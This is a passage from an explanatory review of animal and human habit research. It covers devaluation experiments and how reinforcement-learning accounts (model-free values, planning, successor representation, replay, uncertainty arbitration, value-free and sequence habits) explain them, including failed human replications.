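Millidge argues that brains do something similar, since an animal's reward for eating changes several times a day and its model-free values would be of little use if each change made them obsolete. Insects adjust to hunger without a cortex, which suggests a simple mechanism. A commenter on the post asked why hunger couldn't be one more input to ordinary model-free learning. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) sets out a theory of this kind, with reward defined as in Ozawa and colleagues' model of thirst and salt need. The reward rule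 is fixed and takes the animal's internal state as input. A 2-unit pellet gives a rat that is 5 units short of food a reward of 2, because it brings the rat 2 units closer to its ideal state, while a rat that is short of nothing gets −2.

Such an agent can store one value for pressing when hungry and another for pressing when full. But it has to learn the second value by pressing when full, unless it can generalize from similar states. Millidge replied to the commenter by citing the salt-lever experiment, in which rats adjusted without such learning. Another commenter attributed that result to planning, but Millidge disagreed because the response seemed too basic to need a planner. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because the rats would have gone to the lever whether they reweighted values or predicted saltiness.

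Overtrained animals offer a possible test. If their pressing depended on reward bases with one broad component for food, a change in general hunger should affect it immediately, but filling up on one flavor should not. Consistent with the first prediction, Niv and colleagues reported that overtrained rats press somewhat less when full, whether or not they have eaten the food in that state before. Consistent with the second, overtrained mice kept pressing after drinking their fill of chocolate or vanilla. However, these experiments were not designed to test reward bases, and a less familiar bodily state could also explain the drop in pressing.

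The table compares the algorithms by an agent's first choice after a change several steps away. In each case, the agent has learned about the change at the place where it happened but has not yet traveled there from the starting point. Most rows are based on Russek and colleagues' simulations, and the last is inferred from what reward bases store.

| What the agent uses | Changed reward on the usual route | Better reward off the usual route | Usual route blocked |
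|---|---|---|---|
| Model-free values, with or without a one-step search | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Full planning | Adjusts | Adjusts | Adjusts |
| Successor representation | Adjusts | Fails | Fails |
| Successor representation, rebuilt before each choice | Adjusts | Fails | Adjusts |
| Model-free values with enough replay | Adjusts | Adjusts | Adjusts |
| Successor representation with enough replay | Adjusts | Adjusts | Adjusts |
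| Reward bases | Adjusts if the change is a reweighting | Fails | Fails |

A standard devaluation experiment tests only the first of these changes. A rat that passes it might be planning, but the table lists four other mechanisms that would produce the same result.

### Which changes do people adjust to?

*Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes one of the experiments that have tried to separate these possibilities in people. Participants first see two sequences of three images, each ending in a different reward. They then see only the second and third images, with one of two changes. In reward revaluation, the two rewards swap places. In transition revaluation, the third images swap places and keep their rewards. Either way, the starting image that used to lead to the larger reward now leads to the smaller one. Participants then say which starting image they prefer, without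 having seen either since the change.

A full planner should adapt equally well to swapped rewards (reward revaluation) and swapped images (transition revaluation), while the successor representation alone should adapt only to swapped rewards. Fifty-eight people each played 20 such games, including some in which nothing changed. Their preferences shifted more after reward revaluation than after transition revaluation (p < 0.01), but more after transition revaluation than after no change (p < 0.001). They also took longer to answer after transition revaluation. A mixture of the two algorithms predicts this pattern, but neither does alone.

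The gap might mean only that people find new rewards easier to learn than new sequences. A second experiment addressed this with a version of the drinking-tube problem. Participants moved through the rooms of a castle, and a large new reward appeared behind a door they had learned not to choose. Only rewards had changed, but the successor representation should still fail. The analysis excluded 27 of the 115 people recruited online because they had not learned the original task. The remaining participants changed their first move less often in this condition than after ordinary reward revaluation (p = 0.004), and about as often as when the route changed (p = 0.58). People therefore seem to store some long-range predictions that depend on their old choices. The results don't show how people partly overcome the limits of those predictions, because either planning at the moment of choice or replay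 beforehand could do this.

Momennejad, Otto and colleagues (2018), in *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning*, looked for replay by scanning the brains of 24 people. The participants played thieves searching buildings for money. In each game they chose left or right in a first room, which took them to one of two further rooms. There they chose again and collected money. They then practiced only in the later rooms. In two of the four games, the amounts in those rooms changed so that the other first choice became better. At the end, participants made the first choice four times without finding out what it earned.

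People switched toward the newly better move when the amounts had changed (p < 0.0001) but showed no such shift in the control games (p = 0.92). During practice, they had three 30-second rests. A face always marked the first room and scenes marked the later rooms, or the reverse. This let the researchers train a program to recognize from brain activity whether a person was thinking of the first room's type of image. The researchers ignored the first ten seconds of each rest to avoid picking up traces of the images just seen.

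Participants with stronger signs of the first room during rest switched more in the games with changed amounts (rank correlation 0.54, p = 0.007). This relation was absent in the control games (−0.13, p = 0.55), and the two correlations differed (p = 0.02). Signs of the later rooms, which participants had just been looking at, didn't predict switching. Evidence of replay was strongest in the first rest, when the new amounts were most surprising, and fell by the third (p = 0.007). This fits prioritized sweeping, a computer science method in which a surprising result makes the agent replay the steps that could have led to it.

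The correlation comes from only 24 people and can't show that replay caused the switching. Someone who spent the rest period thinking the problem through would produce the same brain signal, whether or not any stored value changed. But Momennejad and colleagues cite earlier behavioral experiments in which altering the rest periods affected how well people combined separately learned facts, which gives the causal claim some independent support.

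A later paper, *The roles of online and offline replay in planning*, reported results that seem to conflict with a link between replay at rest and greater flexibility. The researchers suggest that the results differ because people in their experiment had to adjust from one trial to the next, while in the revaluation experiments several minutes separated learning from the test. Replay at rest can prepare one new set of values in that time, but it is poorly suited to switching back and forth between several.

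Replay can also be very fast. *Model-based learning retrospectively updates model-free values* cites magnetic recordings of human brain activity that showed a backward replay signal 160 milliseconds after a reward. The signal was associated with learning the value of a path the person had not taken. If stored values can change that quickly, a few seconds between devaluation and test may be enough to make a model-free learner and a planner hard to tell apart.

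### Two controllers and their uncertainty

None of these algorithms alone explains why the same animal adjusts at one point in training but not at another. *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) proposed that the brain runs a planner and a model-free learner side by side and follows whichever is more certain. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013) traces how pairing planning with goal-directed action, and model-free learning with habit, shaped later research on people.

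Daw and colleagues proposed two systems partly because of studies of rats with brain damage. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum stay sensitive to devaluation even after overtraining, whereas rats with damage to the prelimbic cortex, a frontal region, ignore devaluation even after only moderate training. Each system can apparently control the behavior when the other is damaged.

In the model, each controller holds a range of possible values for every action, and a wider range means more uncertainty. The brain uses only the estimate with the smaller variance and chooses actions with higher values more often. After devaluation in the lever example, the planner's estimate for pressing is 0 and the model-free learner's is 9. The rat presses if the model-free estimate has the smaller variance. Devaluation away from the lever does not make that estimate more uncertain, so it can have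 a small variance and still be wrong.

Both controllers start out equally uncertain. The planner becomes certain sooner because anything it learns about one step immediately affects its values for all earlier steps, while the model-free learner has to pass the same information back one step at a time.

Some uncertainty remains even with more experience, because the model assumes that the task may change and that old observations gradually become less relevant. This affects the model-free learner more because it uses data less efficiently. But each step of the planner's search adds some error, which reading a stored value does not, because the brain can't explore every path exactly.

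Which controller ends up more certain therefore depends on the response:

- For lever pressing, two steps from the food, the planner leads early in training. The errors of the longer search then outweigh its advantage, and after many rewarded trials the model-free learner takes over. Overtrained pressing becomes insensitive to devaluation.
- For magazine entry, one step from the food, the search is short enough for the planner to stay ahead. Entry remains sensitive however long the training lasts.
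- With two responses for two foods, the animal's experience is spread over more situations, and each stored value rests on fewer recent observations. The planner stays ahead even for pressing.

Simulations over 100 rewarded trials reproduced all three results. The evidence from animals is weaker for the second result. In the rat data that Daw and colleagues used, devaluation reduced magazine entries after long training, but the effect was statistically significant only when these entries were pooled with those of two groups of brain-damaged rats. The mice that kept pressing after overtraining but checked the food tray less often are a later example of this result.

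The third result may help explain why rats stay sensitive to devaluation when each lever is available at a different time, which is hard to explain with Dickinson's rate-correlation account. In the uncertainty model, control depends on how much recent experience the rat has of each response, so in principle the two levers need not be present together. The model also predicts that an unexpected change in the task should return control to the planner, because the change makes old data less useful. Nelson's overtrained rats did become sensitive again when the schedule or the size of the reward changed.

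The model has more difficulty explaining the effects of reward schedules. It divides behavior into separate trials and does not represent how fast a rat presses, so it does not explain the difference between ratio and interval schedules that remained when Dickinson, Nicholas and Adams matched the probability of reward. It also does not easily explain why some rats are insensitive to devaluation at first and become sensitive with more training. In the model, the planner should control behavior early in training, so these rats would have to be planning with too little knowledge of what the lever does.

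Daw and colleagues propose that incentive learning occurs because tasting the food reduces the planner's uncertainty enough for it to control behavior. The usual view is that tasting teaches the rat the food's new value. These accounts can be tested against each other in rats whose model-free system no longer works. If the usual view is right, those rats would still have to taste the food in its new state before they press less. If Daw and colleagues are right, the rats should press less without tasting it, because the planner no longer has a competing controller.

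## What is a habit, and does forming one erase the goal-directed knowledge?

An overtrained rat that keeps pressing for food it would refuse to eat may have lost the knowledge that the lever produces that food, or it may still have that knowledge and not use it. Bouton points out that Perez and Dickinson assume a habit erases the earlier knowledge. In Daw and colleagues' model, the knowledge remains in the planner, which loses only its control over the response. Researchers have looked for surviving knowledge by damaging or silencing parts of the brain, and by moving trained rats to a different box.

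### Damage to the frontal cortex and the striatum

A 2003 experiment compared two regions of the rat's frontal cortex, the prelimbic cortex and the infralimbic cortex directly below it. Before any training, the experimenters destroyed the prelimbic cortex in eleven rats and the infralimbic cortex in eleven others, and gave ten more a sham operation. They later excluded five rats whose damage had spread too far or affected only one side, which left seven in the infralimbic group.

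Every rat learned to press a different lever in each of two boxes, which differed in size, color and layout. In one box it earned about 500 rewards over 20 sessions. In the other it earned 50 rewards of a different food over five sessions. Before the test, the rat ate one of the foods freely for an hour. It then spent 15 minutes with each lever, without rewards. The experimenters later repeated the test with the other food.

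| Rats | Effect of devaluation after 50 rewards | Effect of devaluation after 500 rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Sham operation | Pressed less | No difference |
| Prelimbic damage | No difference | No difference |
| Infralimbic damage | Pressed less | Pressed less |

The overall pattern was statistically significant (p < 0.05), though seven rats is a small group. All three groups pressed at similar rates by the end of training, and all three rejected the food they had just eaten. They also visited the food tray less when its food was devalued, whatever their training, so both kinds of damage seem to have specifically affected the control of pressing.

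The result for the prelimbic group is hard to interpret. Balleine and Dezfouli (2019), in *Hierarchical Action Control*, warn that a rat with such damage may have trouble recalling the outcome or acting on what it recalls, even though its pressing has not become a habit. The knowledge may also not stay in this region. *Coordination des actions et des habitudes* reports from temporary inactivation experiments that rats need the prelimbic cortex to acquire goal-directed responding, but only for a limited time.

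Overtrained rats with infralimbic damage pressed less for the devalued food, which confusion can't explain. But the damage came before training and may have prevented a habit from forming, so these rats can't show what happens to goal-directed knowledge once a habit exists.

Silencing a region after training avoids this problem. Bouton cites work by Coutureau and Killcross in which suppressing the habit circuit restored goal-directed control. *Habitual Behavior Is Mediated by a Shift in Response-Outcome Encoding* reports that using light to inhibit the infralimbic cortex of mice just as they pressed out of habit made them sensitive to a change in what pressing produced. The mice could have learned about that change as it happened, so a devaluation test is better evidence that old knowledge survives. Overtrained mice passed such a test when Manusky and colleagues silenced part of the striatum.

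The striatum shows a similar division. In *Lesions of dorsolateral striatum preserve outcome expectancy but disrupt habit formation*, Yin, Knowlton and Balleine (2004) trained rats to press for sucrose on interval schedules and then paired the sucrose with illness. Intact rats kept pressing, while rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum pressed less. Both groups cut their sucrose drinking by a similar amount, so a stronger aversion in the damaged rats does not explain the difference in pressing. In 2005, Yin and other colleagues found that damage to the neighboring dorsomedial striatum had the opposite effect, making rats ignore devaluation after training that leaves intact rats sensitive to it.

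The infralimbic cortex may not be specific to habits, however. In an experiment that Bouton describes, silencing it reduced rats' pressing after extensive practice but not after moderate practice. Yet a devaluation test showed that the extensively practiced pressing was goal-directed. The region may therefore matter for any well-practiced response, whether or not it has become a habit.

### Moving the rat to another box

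Bouton's laboratory then asked why so much practice had not produced a habit. Near the end of training, the rats had also started sessions in a second box, where they made a different response. Without those sessions, the same amount of practice did produce a habit. Free pellets in the second box had the same effect as the sessions, even when the rats had nothing to press there. The researchers concluded that the pressing had become a habit and that the unexpected pellets had switched it back to goal-directed action.

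Steinfeld and Bouton tested the effect of the box directly. Rats pressed a lever for pellets for a short time in box A, then practiced extensively in box B. The experimenters paired the pellets with illness in both boxes, then tested the rats in extinction in each. The averse rats pressed as much as controls in box B but less in box A. In another version, averse rats also pressed less than controls in box C, where they had never pressed before.

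These results are hard to reconcile with erasure. The tests delivered no pellets, so a rat in box C couldn't have relearned that pressing produces them. An unfamiliar box might make any rat press less, but that would affect the controls too. The experimenters had also devalued the pellets in every box they used for testing, which rules out an aversion confined to one place. That precaution may be necessary, since *Coordination des actions et des habitudes* found that devaluation had no effect when it took place outside the training box.

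Changing the box could also help clarify the doubtful cases of habit on interval schedules. A rat that never learned what the lever produces should ignore devaluation in every box, while a rat that learned this but presses out of habit should press less after devaluation when tested in a new box.

Unexpected food can restore goal-directed control even when the box stays the same. In one of Bouton's experiments, overtrained rats became sensitive to devaluation after a single session in which pressing earned sucrose pellets instead of grain pellets, or the reverse. In another, eating an unrelated food for half an hour just before the test had the same effect. The second result is clearer evidence that goal-directed knowledge survives, because the rats in the first experiment could have learned something new about pressing during the session with the changed pellets. The second result also supports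 Watson and colleagues' suggestion that feeding an animal before a test can by itself make a habit look goal-directed.

Bouton compares habit learning to extinction. A rat that has stopped pressing because pellets stopped coming will often start again in a different box, so extinction suppresses the earlier learning without removing it. Bouton proposes that a habit likewise inhibits knowledge of the outcome, but mainly in the place where the habit formed. Alternatively, the habit and the knowledge may have additive effects on pressing, and a new box may weaken the habit enough for the effect of devaluation to show. The knowledge survives on both accounts, but the experiments don't show that all of it survives, since a rat with a weakened memory of the outcome might still press somewhat less after devaluation.

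Most of this evidence comes from one laboratory, but others have also found that a habit can be specific to one setting. In *Premotor cortex is critical for goal-directed actions*, mice worked on a ratio schedule in one setting and an interval schedule in another. After devaluation, the same mice pressed less in the ratio setting but not in the interval setting, although the difference between the settings was only borderline significant (p = 0.05).

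### A habit without a value

If the goal-directed knowledge survives, a habit must be something the animal learns in addition to it. On the model-free account, a habit is a stored value that has gone out of date. In 2019, Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig proposed that a habit contains no value. In their view, repeating a response in a situation makes an animal more likely to repeat it there, whether or not the response was rewarded. In a related chapter, Miller, Ludvig and colleagues argue that this view fits psychologists' descriptions of habits since William James better than reinforcement learning does.

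The researchers behind *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* use the same learning rule. In a simple form, it is

*H* ← *H* + α(*A* − *H*)

where *H* is the strength of the link between the situation and a response, and α is the learning rate. *A* is 1 for the response the animal has just made and 0 for the others it could have made. Unlike the temporal-difference update, the rule contains no reward. With a learning rate of 0.1, ten presses raise the strength of pressing from 0 to 0.65, and fifty raise it almost to 1.

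This rule can't determine which response is worth making. Another process must first make the animal favor the rewarded response, and the habit then comes to match that preference. As Balleine and Dezfouli explain, Miller and colleagues attribute this initial preference to both model-based planning and model-free values, so their theory counts model-free learning as part of goal-directed control rather than habit.

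The theory predicts that habit strength depends on how often someone has made a response, not on how much reward it brought. Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, tested this in people by varying frequency and reward separately. Participants showed stronger habits in a later test for responses they had chosen more often in training. This measure of habit was largely unrelated to measures based on value.

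As Adams had found, repetition alone does not make rats' pressing insensitive to devaluation. Rats in one of Bouton's experiments stayed sensitive after about 1,054 rewarded presses, all made during 30-second tones. These rats earned pellets during only about half of the tones. Rats that earned pellets during every tone developed a habit after the same number of rewarded presses. Bouton suggests that animals stop attending to what they are doing once the reward is predictable. Someone who holds a repetition theory could reply that the uncertain reward kept the goal-directed system in control despite a strong habit, but they would then need a rule for which system controls behavior that depends on more than the number of presses.

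### Dopamine signals for repeated actions

The term *A* − *H* is an action prediction error, the difference between what the animal did and how strongly the situation predicted it. *Dopamine role in learning and action inference* proposes that some dopamine neurons carry this signal, which would teach a habit system to imitate the goal-directed one. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, found such a signal in mice.

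The mice heard a burst of mixed tones and chose a port on the left or right, depending on whether the tones were mostly low or mostly high. The researchers measured dopamine in the tail of the striatum, at its rear end. It rose when a mouse moved toward the side opposite the recorded half of the brain, and hardly responded to reward. This alone could have been a simple movement signal, but three further results suggest otherwise:

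- The signal shrank as the mice learned the task, even after the researchers accounted for changes in speed and turning.
- When white noise replaced a familiar sound, the signal grew again although the mice were making a familiar movement.
- Rewards that were larger or smaller than expected did not significantly change the signal. In the ventral striatum, a region further forward, they changed dopamine as a reward prediction error would.

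Greenstreet and colleagues then triggered dopamine release in the tail of the striatum as mice chose a side. Over the session, the mice increasingly favored that side. The stimulation didn't bias the choice on the trial when it occurred, so it seems to have strengthened a link that influenced later choices. Triggering dopamine release when the outcome arrived had no such effect.

The region also became more important with practice. Silencing its neurons had little effect early in training, but biased the mice's choices more and more once they were choosing correctly over 65% of the time. A simulation with two learners reproduced this change. The learner that used only action prediction errors failed the task on its own because it kept repeating random choices. When combined with a reward-based learner, it sped up learning and eventually controlled the choices.

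Control could pass between the learners only if the simulated reward-based learner forgot its preferred actions as its prediction errors became small. This is a limited kind of erasure, because the stored preference for an action fades but the simulated agent keeps its estimates of what each situation is worth.

Greenstreet and colleagues expect such habits to survive devaluation, because the error signal doesn't depend on reward and so can't reflect its loss of value. But they report no devaluation test in their mice, and the tail of the striatum is not the dorsolateral area that Yin and colleagues damaged. Their results establish that the brain has a teaching signal of the kind a value-free habit requires, but it remains unproven whether that signal keeps overtrained rats pressing.

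### A habit as a sequence of actions

Dezfouli and Balleine proposed that a habit is a group of movements that the animal selects as a single unit. An untrained rat decides to press, then decides to go to the food magazine. With practice, it combines approaching the lever, pressing and approaching the magazine into one sequence. The rat still makes a goal-directed choice about whether to start the sequence, but after that each movement triggers the next regardless of its result.

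A rat that evaluates only the whole sequence won't notice a change in the outcome of a step inside it. But the pellet seems to be the reason the rat performs the sequence. Balleine and Dezfouli accept that devaluing the outcome of the whole sequence should reduce it, and argue that the habit persists only if the devalued outcome belongs to a response inside the sequence. Unless researchers can identify where a sequence begins and ends before the test, the theory can explain the result whether or not devaluation reduces responding.

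In *Actions, Action Sequences and Habits*, Dezfouli and Balleine (2013) derived a prediction that can be tested without devaluing food. People made a first choice that usually led to one of two slot machines, and occasionally to the other, then chose one of that machine's two arms. On the model-free account, the second choice should depend on which machine they reached. If people sometimes select both choices together as one sequence, they should repeat a rewarded pair of choices even when the first leads to the less likely machine.

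People repeated the second move, but only when they also repeated the first. If they had merely confused the two machines, they would have repeated the second move regardless of the first. They also reacted faster when they completed the rewarded sequence (below 379 milliseconds) than when they departed from it (above 437 milliseconds). Rats trained on a similar task with levers also repeated whole sequences. These results are good reasons to believe that animals choose sequences as units, but a sequence learned over a few rewarded trials may differ from a response that persists despite a taste aversion.

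Balleine and Dezfouli also describe a devaluation experiment in which rats pressed less for a devalued food overall, but the drop was smaller for presses followed immediately by a visit to the food magazine than for presses on their own. In another experiment, overtrained pressing became more sensitive to devaluation as the extinction test went on, possibly because the press-and-visit sequence was breaking up without pellets. If so, rats might appear habitual in a very short test and goal-directed in a longer one.

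Balleine and Dezfouli also cite rats that learned two sequences of responses, each earning a different food. Devaluing one food made the rats perform its sequence less often, although the individual responses seemed insensitive to the devaluation. They take this as evidence against value-free habits, since the rats' choice between sequences still reflected the value of the food. A defender of value-free habits could answer that these sequences were goal-directed actions, not habits.

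The brain evidence doesn't fully fit the sequence theory either. In *Opposing roles of the dorsolateral and dorsomedial striatum*, damage to the prelimbic or infralimbic cortex did not affect how well rats learned a sequence of actions. If habits are sequences, infralimbic damage must keep overtrained rats goal-directed without impairing sequence learning, perhaps by changing when they use a learned sequence.

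### One system that plans and remembers

Okitsu and Sakai (2026), in *A single reinforcement learning model to unify habit formation and Pavlovian-instrumental interaction*, dispense with a separate habit system. Their simulated agent predicts the results of its next three actions and uses a stored value for everything beyond them:

*Q* = *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + γ³*V*

The three *r* terms are the predicted rewards of those actions, and *V* is the stored value of the situation they lead to. Three actions are just enough to approach the lever, go to the magazine and eat. The agent considers every sequence of three actions and uses the one with the highest total.

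Okitsu and Sakai trained the agent on a 30-second interval schedule for 1 to 40 half-hour sessions, with ten runs for each length of training. They then changed the reward for eating the food from 1 to −1 and tested the agent for five minutes. The more training it had received, the less devaluation reduced its pressing. To check whether this result depended on what the agent learned during the test, they also compared tests with and without devaluation with all learning switched off. The effect of devaluation still shrank with training.

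The agent learns what each action leads to faster than it learns long-term values. Early in training, it prefers the lever because it expects food within three steps, and that reason disappears when the food becomes bad. Later, *V* reflects many past rewards and can still favor the lever. Even a small remaining advantage matters because the agent's choices are very sensitive to value. With the settings in these simulations, an advantage of 0.02 makes one action about 20 times as likely as another.

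In this model, the agent forms a habit without forgetting anything. It correctly predicts the devalued food and still presses the lever. The model also needs no arbiter to compare the uncertainty of two systems. But Okitsu and Sakai directly gave the agent the new reward for eating, so the simulation can't explain why real rats sometimes have to taste a food again. They also didn't simulate a change of box. To reproduce Steinfeld and Bouton's result, the agent would have to learn values that depend on the box, while its predictions about the lever carried over to new boxes.

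### What would weaken the habit after the reward changes?

The theories disagree most clearly about which experiences would get rid of a habit. If a habit is an out-of-date value, pressing the lever for devalued food should gradually weaken it, as in the earlier example with a lever and a magazine.

If repetition alone builds a habit, pressing a lever for bad food strengthens the habit, and only doing something else in the same situation weakens it. If pressing starts with a strength of 1 and grooming with a strength of 0, and the learning rate is 0.1, then after the rat grooms seven times in front of the lever, pressing falls to 0.48 and grooming rises to 0.52. Either the rat's goal-directed system or an experimenter who blocks the lever must make the rat groom those seven times. The Brown Daily Herald's *Study suggests habits formed by repetition not reward* (2019) contrasts this with the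 value-based view, on which relearning what an outcome is worth should be enough to weaken the habit.

| What the habit stores | What weakens it | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| An out-of-date value | Experiencing the poorer reward after the response | Over several trials, depending on the learning rate |
| A link strengthened by repetition | Making a different response in the same situation | Over several such responses; never if the animal keeps pressing |
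| A sequence chosen as a unit | Re-evaluating the whole sequence, or breaking it into separate actions | Possibly at once, or within one extinction test |
| A long-term value used after a short search | Updating that value by experience; the search itself adjusts as soon as the agent knows the new reward | Slowly for the part that depends on the stored value |

Balleine and Dezfouli report that when pressing delivers the devalued food again, overtrained rats stop about as quickly as moderately trained ones. This seems too fast for a habit that can only weaken gradually. The devalued food may instead restore goal-directed control while leaving the habit as strong as before. In support of this explanation, rats with damage to the goal-directed network keep pressing even when the lever delivers food they won't eat.

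An out-of-date value doesn't easily explain why those damaged rats kept pressing. A model-free learner doesn't need a planner to learn that pressing is no longer rewarding, so its value for pressing should fall with every pellet the rat leaves uneaten. The continued pressing fits a repetition habit better, unless the rats were learning too slowly for the decline to show during the test.

Ordinary extinction, however, is hard for the repetition account to explain. Overtrained rats press less as a test without pellets goes on, but the repetition rule alone predicts that every unrewarded press will keep the habit strong. Miller and colleagues can attribute the decline to the model-free values in their goal-directed system.

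A more decisive experiment would start with overtrained rats whose goal-directed network no longer works. One group would press for devalued pellets for several days while another stayed away from the lever, and then both would take an extinction test. If the habit is an out-of-date value, the rats that kept pressing should press less in the test than the others. If it depends only on repetition, they should press at least as much.

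## Do people form habits that ignore devaluation?

Most of the evidence that long practice makes behavior insensitive to devaluation comes from rats and mice. The effect has been much harder to produce in people, and psychologists disagree about whether people who keep working for a devalued reward are acting out of habit.

Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty (2009), in *A specific role for posterior dorsolateral striatum in human habit learning*, reported the first success in training people to form habits that ignore devaluation. Hungry volunteers lay in a brain scanner and pressed buttons to earn M&Ms and corn chips, which they ate after the scan. An abstract image signaled which food they could earn, and a diagram showed which button to press. Rewards became available every 10 seconds on average. Sixteen people had two eight-minute sessions on one day, and another 16 had twelve sessions over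 three days.

Each person then ate one of the foods until it stopped being pleasant and went back into the scanner for a three-minute extinction test. People trained for one day cut their pressing for that food more than for the other (p < 0.01), while people trained for three days pressed about equally for both. The difference between the groups was significant (p < 0.05) with or without one outlier from the three-day group. Both groups' liking for the food they ate had fallen by a similar amount.

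As training went on, the images produced a stronger response at the back of the putamen, the human counterpart of the rat's dorsolateral striatum. This fits the finding that rats with damage there stay sensitive to devaluation. But the test was too short to give usable scans, so the researchers could not check whether this region was causing the presses for unwanted food.

### Failures to repeat the result

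In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) described five attempts to produce habits through long training, with 304 people in all. In the first two, participants pressed a foot pedal to avoid a mild shock or a loud noise on one side of the body. The experimenters then devalued the response by disconnecting the shock electrode or removing the earpiece on one side. In the third, participants earned pictures of coins until a "stock market crash" made some coins count against their score. The last two, one in New York and one in Amsterdam, closely copied Tricomi's food task.

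| What people worked for | People | Shorter training | Longer training | Did longer training weaken the effect of devaluation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding a shock | 74 | 2 trials per signal | 33 trials per signal | No (p = 0.19) |
| Avoiding a noise | 72 | 4 trials per signal | 48 or 96 trials per signal | No consistent trend (p = 0.06) |
| Coins | 43 | 32 trials per signal | 160 trials per signal | No (p = 0.21) |
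| M&Ms and corn chips | 64 | 1 day, about 1,900 presses | 3 days, about 8,600 presses | No (F < 1) |
| M&Ms and popcorn | 51 | 1 day, about 2,100 presses | 3 days, about 11,400 presses | No (F < 1) |

People in these experiments generally adjusted well to devaluation. In the shock task, they cut their responses by 74% on the disconnected side and by 2% on the other. The noise task came closest to showing an effect of training, but the people with the most practice were no less sensitive to devaluation than those with the least. In both food experiments, the data were nearly four times as likely if training made no difference as if it did.

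The Amsterdam group also took a faster test, in which each image stayed on the screen for 0.8 seconds and people were told to respond only for the snack they still wanted. They pressed about 22 times for that snack and fewer than 3 times for the other, and the training groups did not differ. Yet people with three days of training agreed more strongly that they had pressed without having to consciously remember to (p = 0.004). Practice may have made pressing feel more automatic without making it harder to stop.

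Two differences from Tricomi's procedure might explain the failures. Tricomi's participants were in a scanner, which is noisy and may be stressful enough to weaken goal-directed control, and de Wit's were not. De Wit's team also reminded participants every day that they could stop pressing if they wanted no more food, whereas Tricomi's participants heard this only on the first day. Her one-day group therefore took the test on the day they heard it, while her three-day group took it two days later. That delay, rather than the extra practice, could have produced the original result, although de Wit and colleagues suspect that the difference in instructions mattered little.

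Several laboratories then repeated the food experiment together, with all three original researchers taking part. Pool, Gera and colleagues (2022) reported in *Determining the effects of training duration on the behavioral expression* that devaluation reduced pressing by a similar amount after short and long training. Gera, Bar Or and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing habit learning in the human brain*, used a scanner, as the original study had, and trained 61 people for one day and 62 for three. Their results were almost the same, so the lack of a scanner probably doesn't explain the earlier failures.

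### Did the habits form on the first day?

The group averages hid large differences between people. Watson and colleagues report that about a third of the participants in the multi-laboratory study pressed much less for the devalued food, while the other two thirds pressed about equally for both foods. That third was enough to produce a significant overall effect of devaluation.

Pool and colleagues suggested that the task creates habits so quickly that most people already have one after a single day, which would leave little for further training to change. They also found that people with more worry and discontent tended to become insensitive to devaluation sooner. Both findings came from analyses they had not planned. Gera and colleagues found a similar split and also concluded that the task produces habits after short training.

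On this interpretation, the failed replications would be evidence that habits form unusually fast. This interpretation depends on treating everyone who kept pressing as habitual, but people can keep pressing for many other reasons.

### Other reasons to keep pressing

Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, point out that people, unlike rats, can plan to take the food home. People who have just eaten too many M&Ms may keep pressing for more because they want some for later and know that nobody will force them to eat them during the test. They may also press because they believe the experimenter is looking for a high score, or because the alternative is to sit and do nothing. Some may say they are full before they are, because they are embarrassed to keep eating or want to finish sooner.

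Some evidence supports the first of these reasons. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues cite experiments in which devaluation worked less well when people could take the food home. In another study, smokers who had just smoked their fill kept working for cigarettes, apparently because they knew they would want them later. As with rats, eating one food can also reduce people's appetite for the other, which could make them press equally for both.

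Even when devaluation succeeds, a person can fail the test because their goal-directed control is weak, however strong or weak their habits are. Researchers have often used these tests to argue that people with obsessive-compulsive disorder form excessive habits. But de Wit and colleagues cite a study in which such patients' failures were related to how well they knew which response produced which outcome. The failures were not related to how well they knew which response went with which signal, although a habit explanation would suggest that they should be.

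De Wit and colleagues cite two studies of healthy people in which those who relied more on model-based planning in a separate decision task adjusted better to devaluation. How much participants relied on model-free learning was unrelated to how well they adjusted. The devaluation test in people therefore seems to measure mainly how well someone plans.

### Turning the reward into a loss

Vázquez-Millán and colleagues tested whether a stronger devaluation would make the apparent habits disappear. They kept Tricomi's task but replaced the snacks with pictures of gold bars and diamonds that counted toward a cash payment of up to €15. They tested 123 students and excluded 16 who could not say which image went with which reward. The remaining 107 had either two training blocks on one day (55 people) or twelve blocks over three days (52 people).

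A message then announced a crisis in which one of the rewards would now cost them money. Participants rated how pleasant they found each reward, from −5 to 5, and took an extinction test. The researchers scored each person's adjustment as

(valued after − valued before) − (devalued after − devalued before)

where each term is a rate of pressing. Someone who pressed three times a second for both rewards, and then dropped to one press a second for the devalued reward only, would score 0 − (1 − 3) = 2. Someone who pressed equally for both throughout would score 0.

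As in the replications, people pressed much less for the devalued reward (p < 0.001), and the amount of training made no significant difference (p = 0.17). The researchers had predicted a single goal-directed group, but the best statistical fit again had two. This time the sensitive group was larger, with 71 people compared with 36 in the "insensitive" group. Most of those 36 had also adjusted to the devaluation, and their average score was similar to that of the *sensitive* groups in the food studies.

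Of the people trained for three days, 77% were in the sensitive group, compared with 56% of those trained for one day (p = 0.04). If one day of training had already given most people a strong habit, it is unclear why two more days would have weakened it. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues suggest that the extra practice made people more familiar with the task and less likely to be confused by the announcement.

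The researchers then tested whether the devaluation had worked least well on the people who adjusted least. They measured its effect by how much more pleasant each person found the valued reward than the devalued one. People with a larger gap tended to adjust their pressing more (rank correlation 0.32, p < 0.001). The insensitive group also found the devalued reward less unpleasant than the sensitive group did.

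The older food data showed the same relation. People whose liking for the eaten food fell further, relative to their liking for the other food, adjusted more in both the multi-laboratory study (0.20, p < 0.001) and the scanner replication (0.28, p = 0.006). The drop in general hunger did not predict how much they adjusted. A group can therefore report much less hunger and rate the food lower on average while many members still want it.

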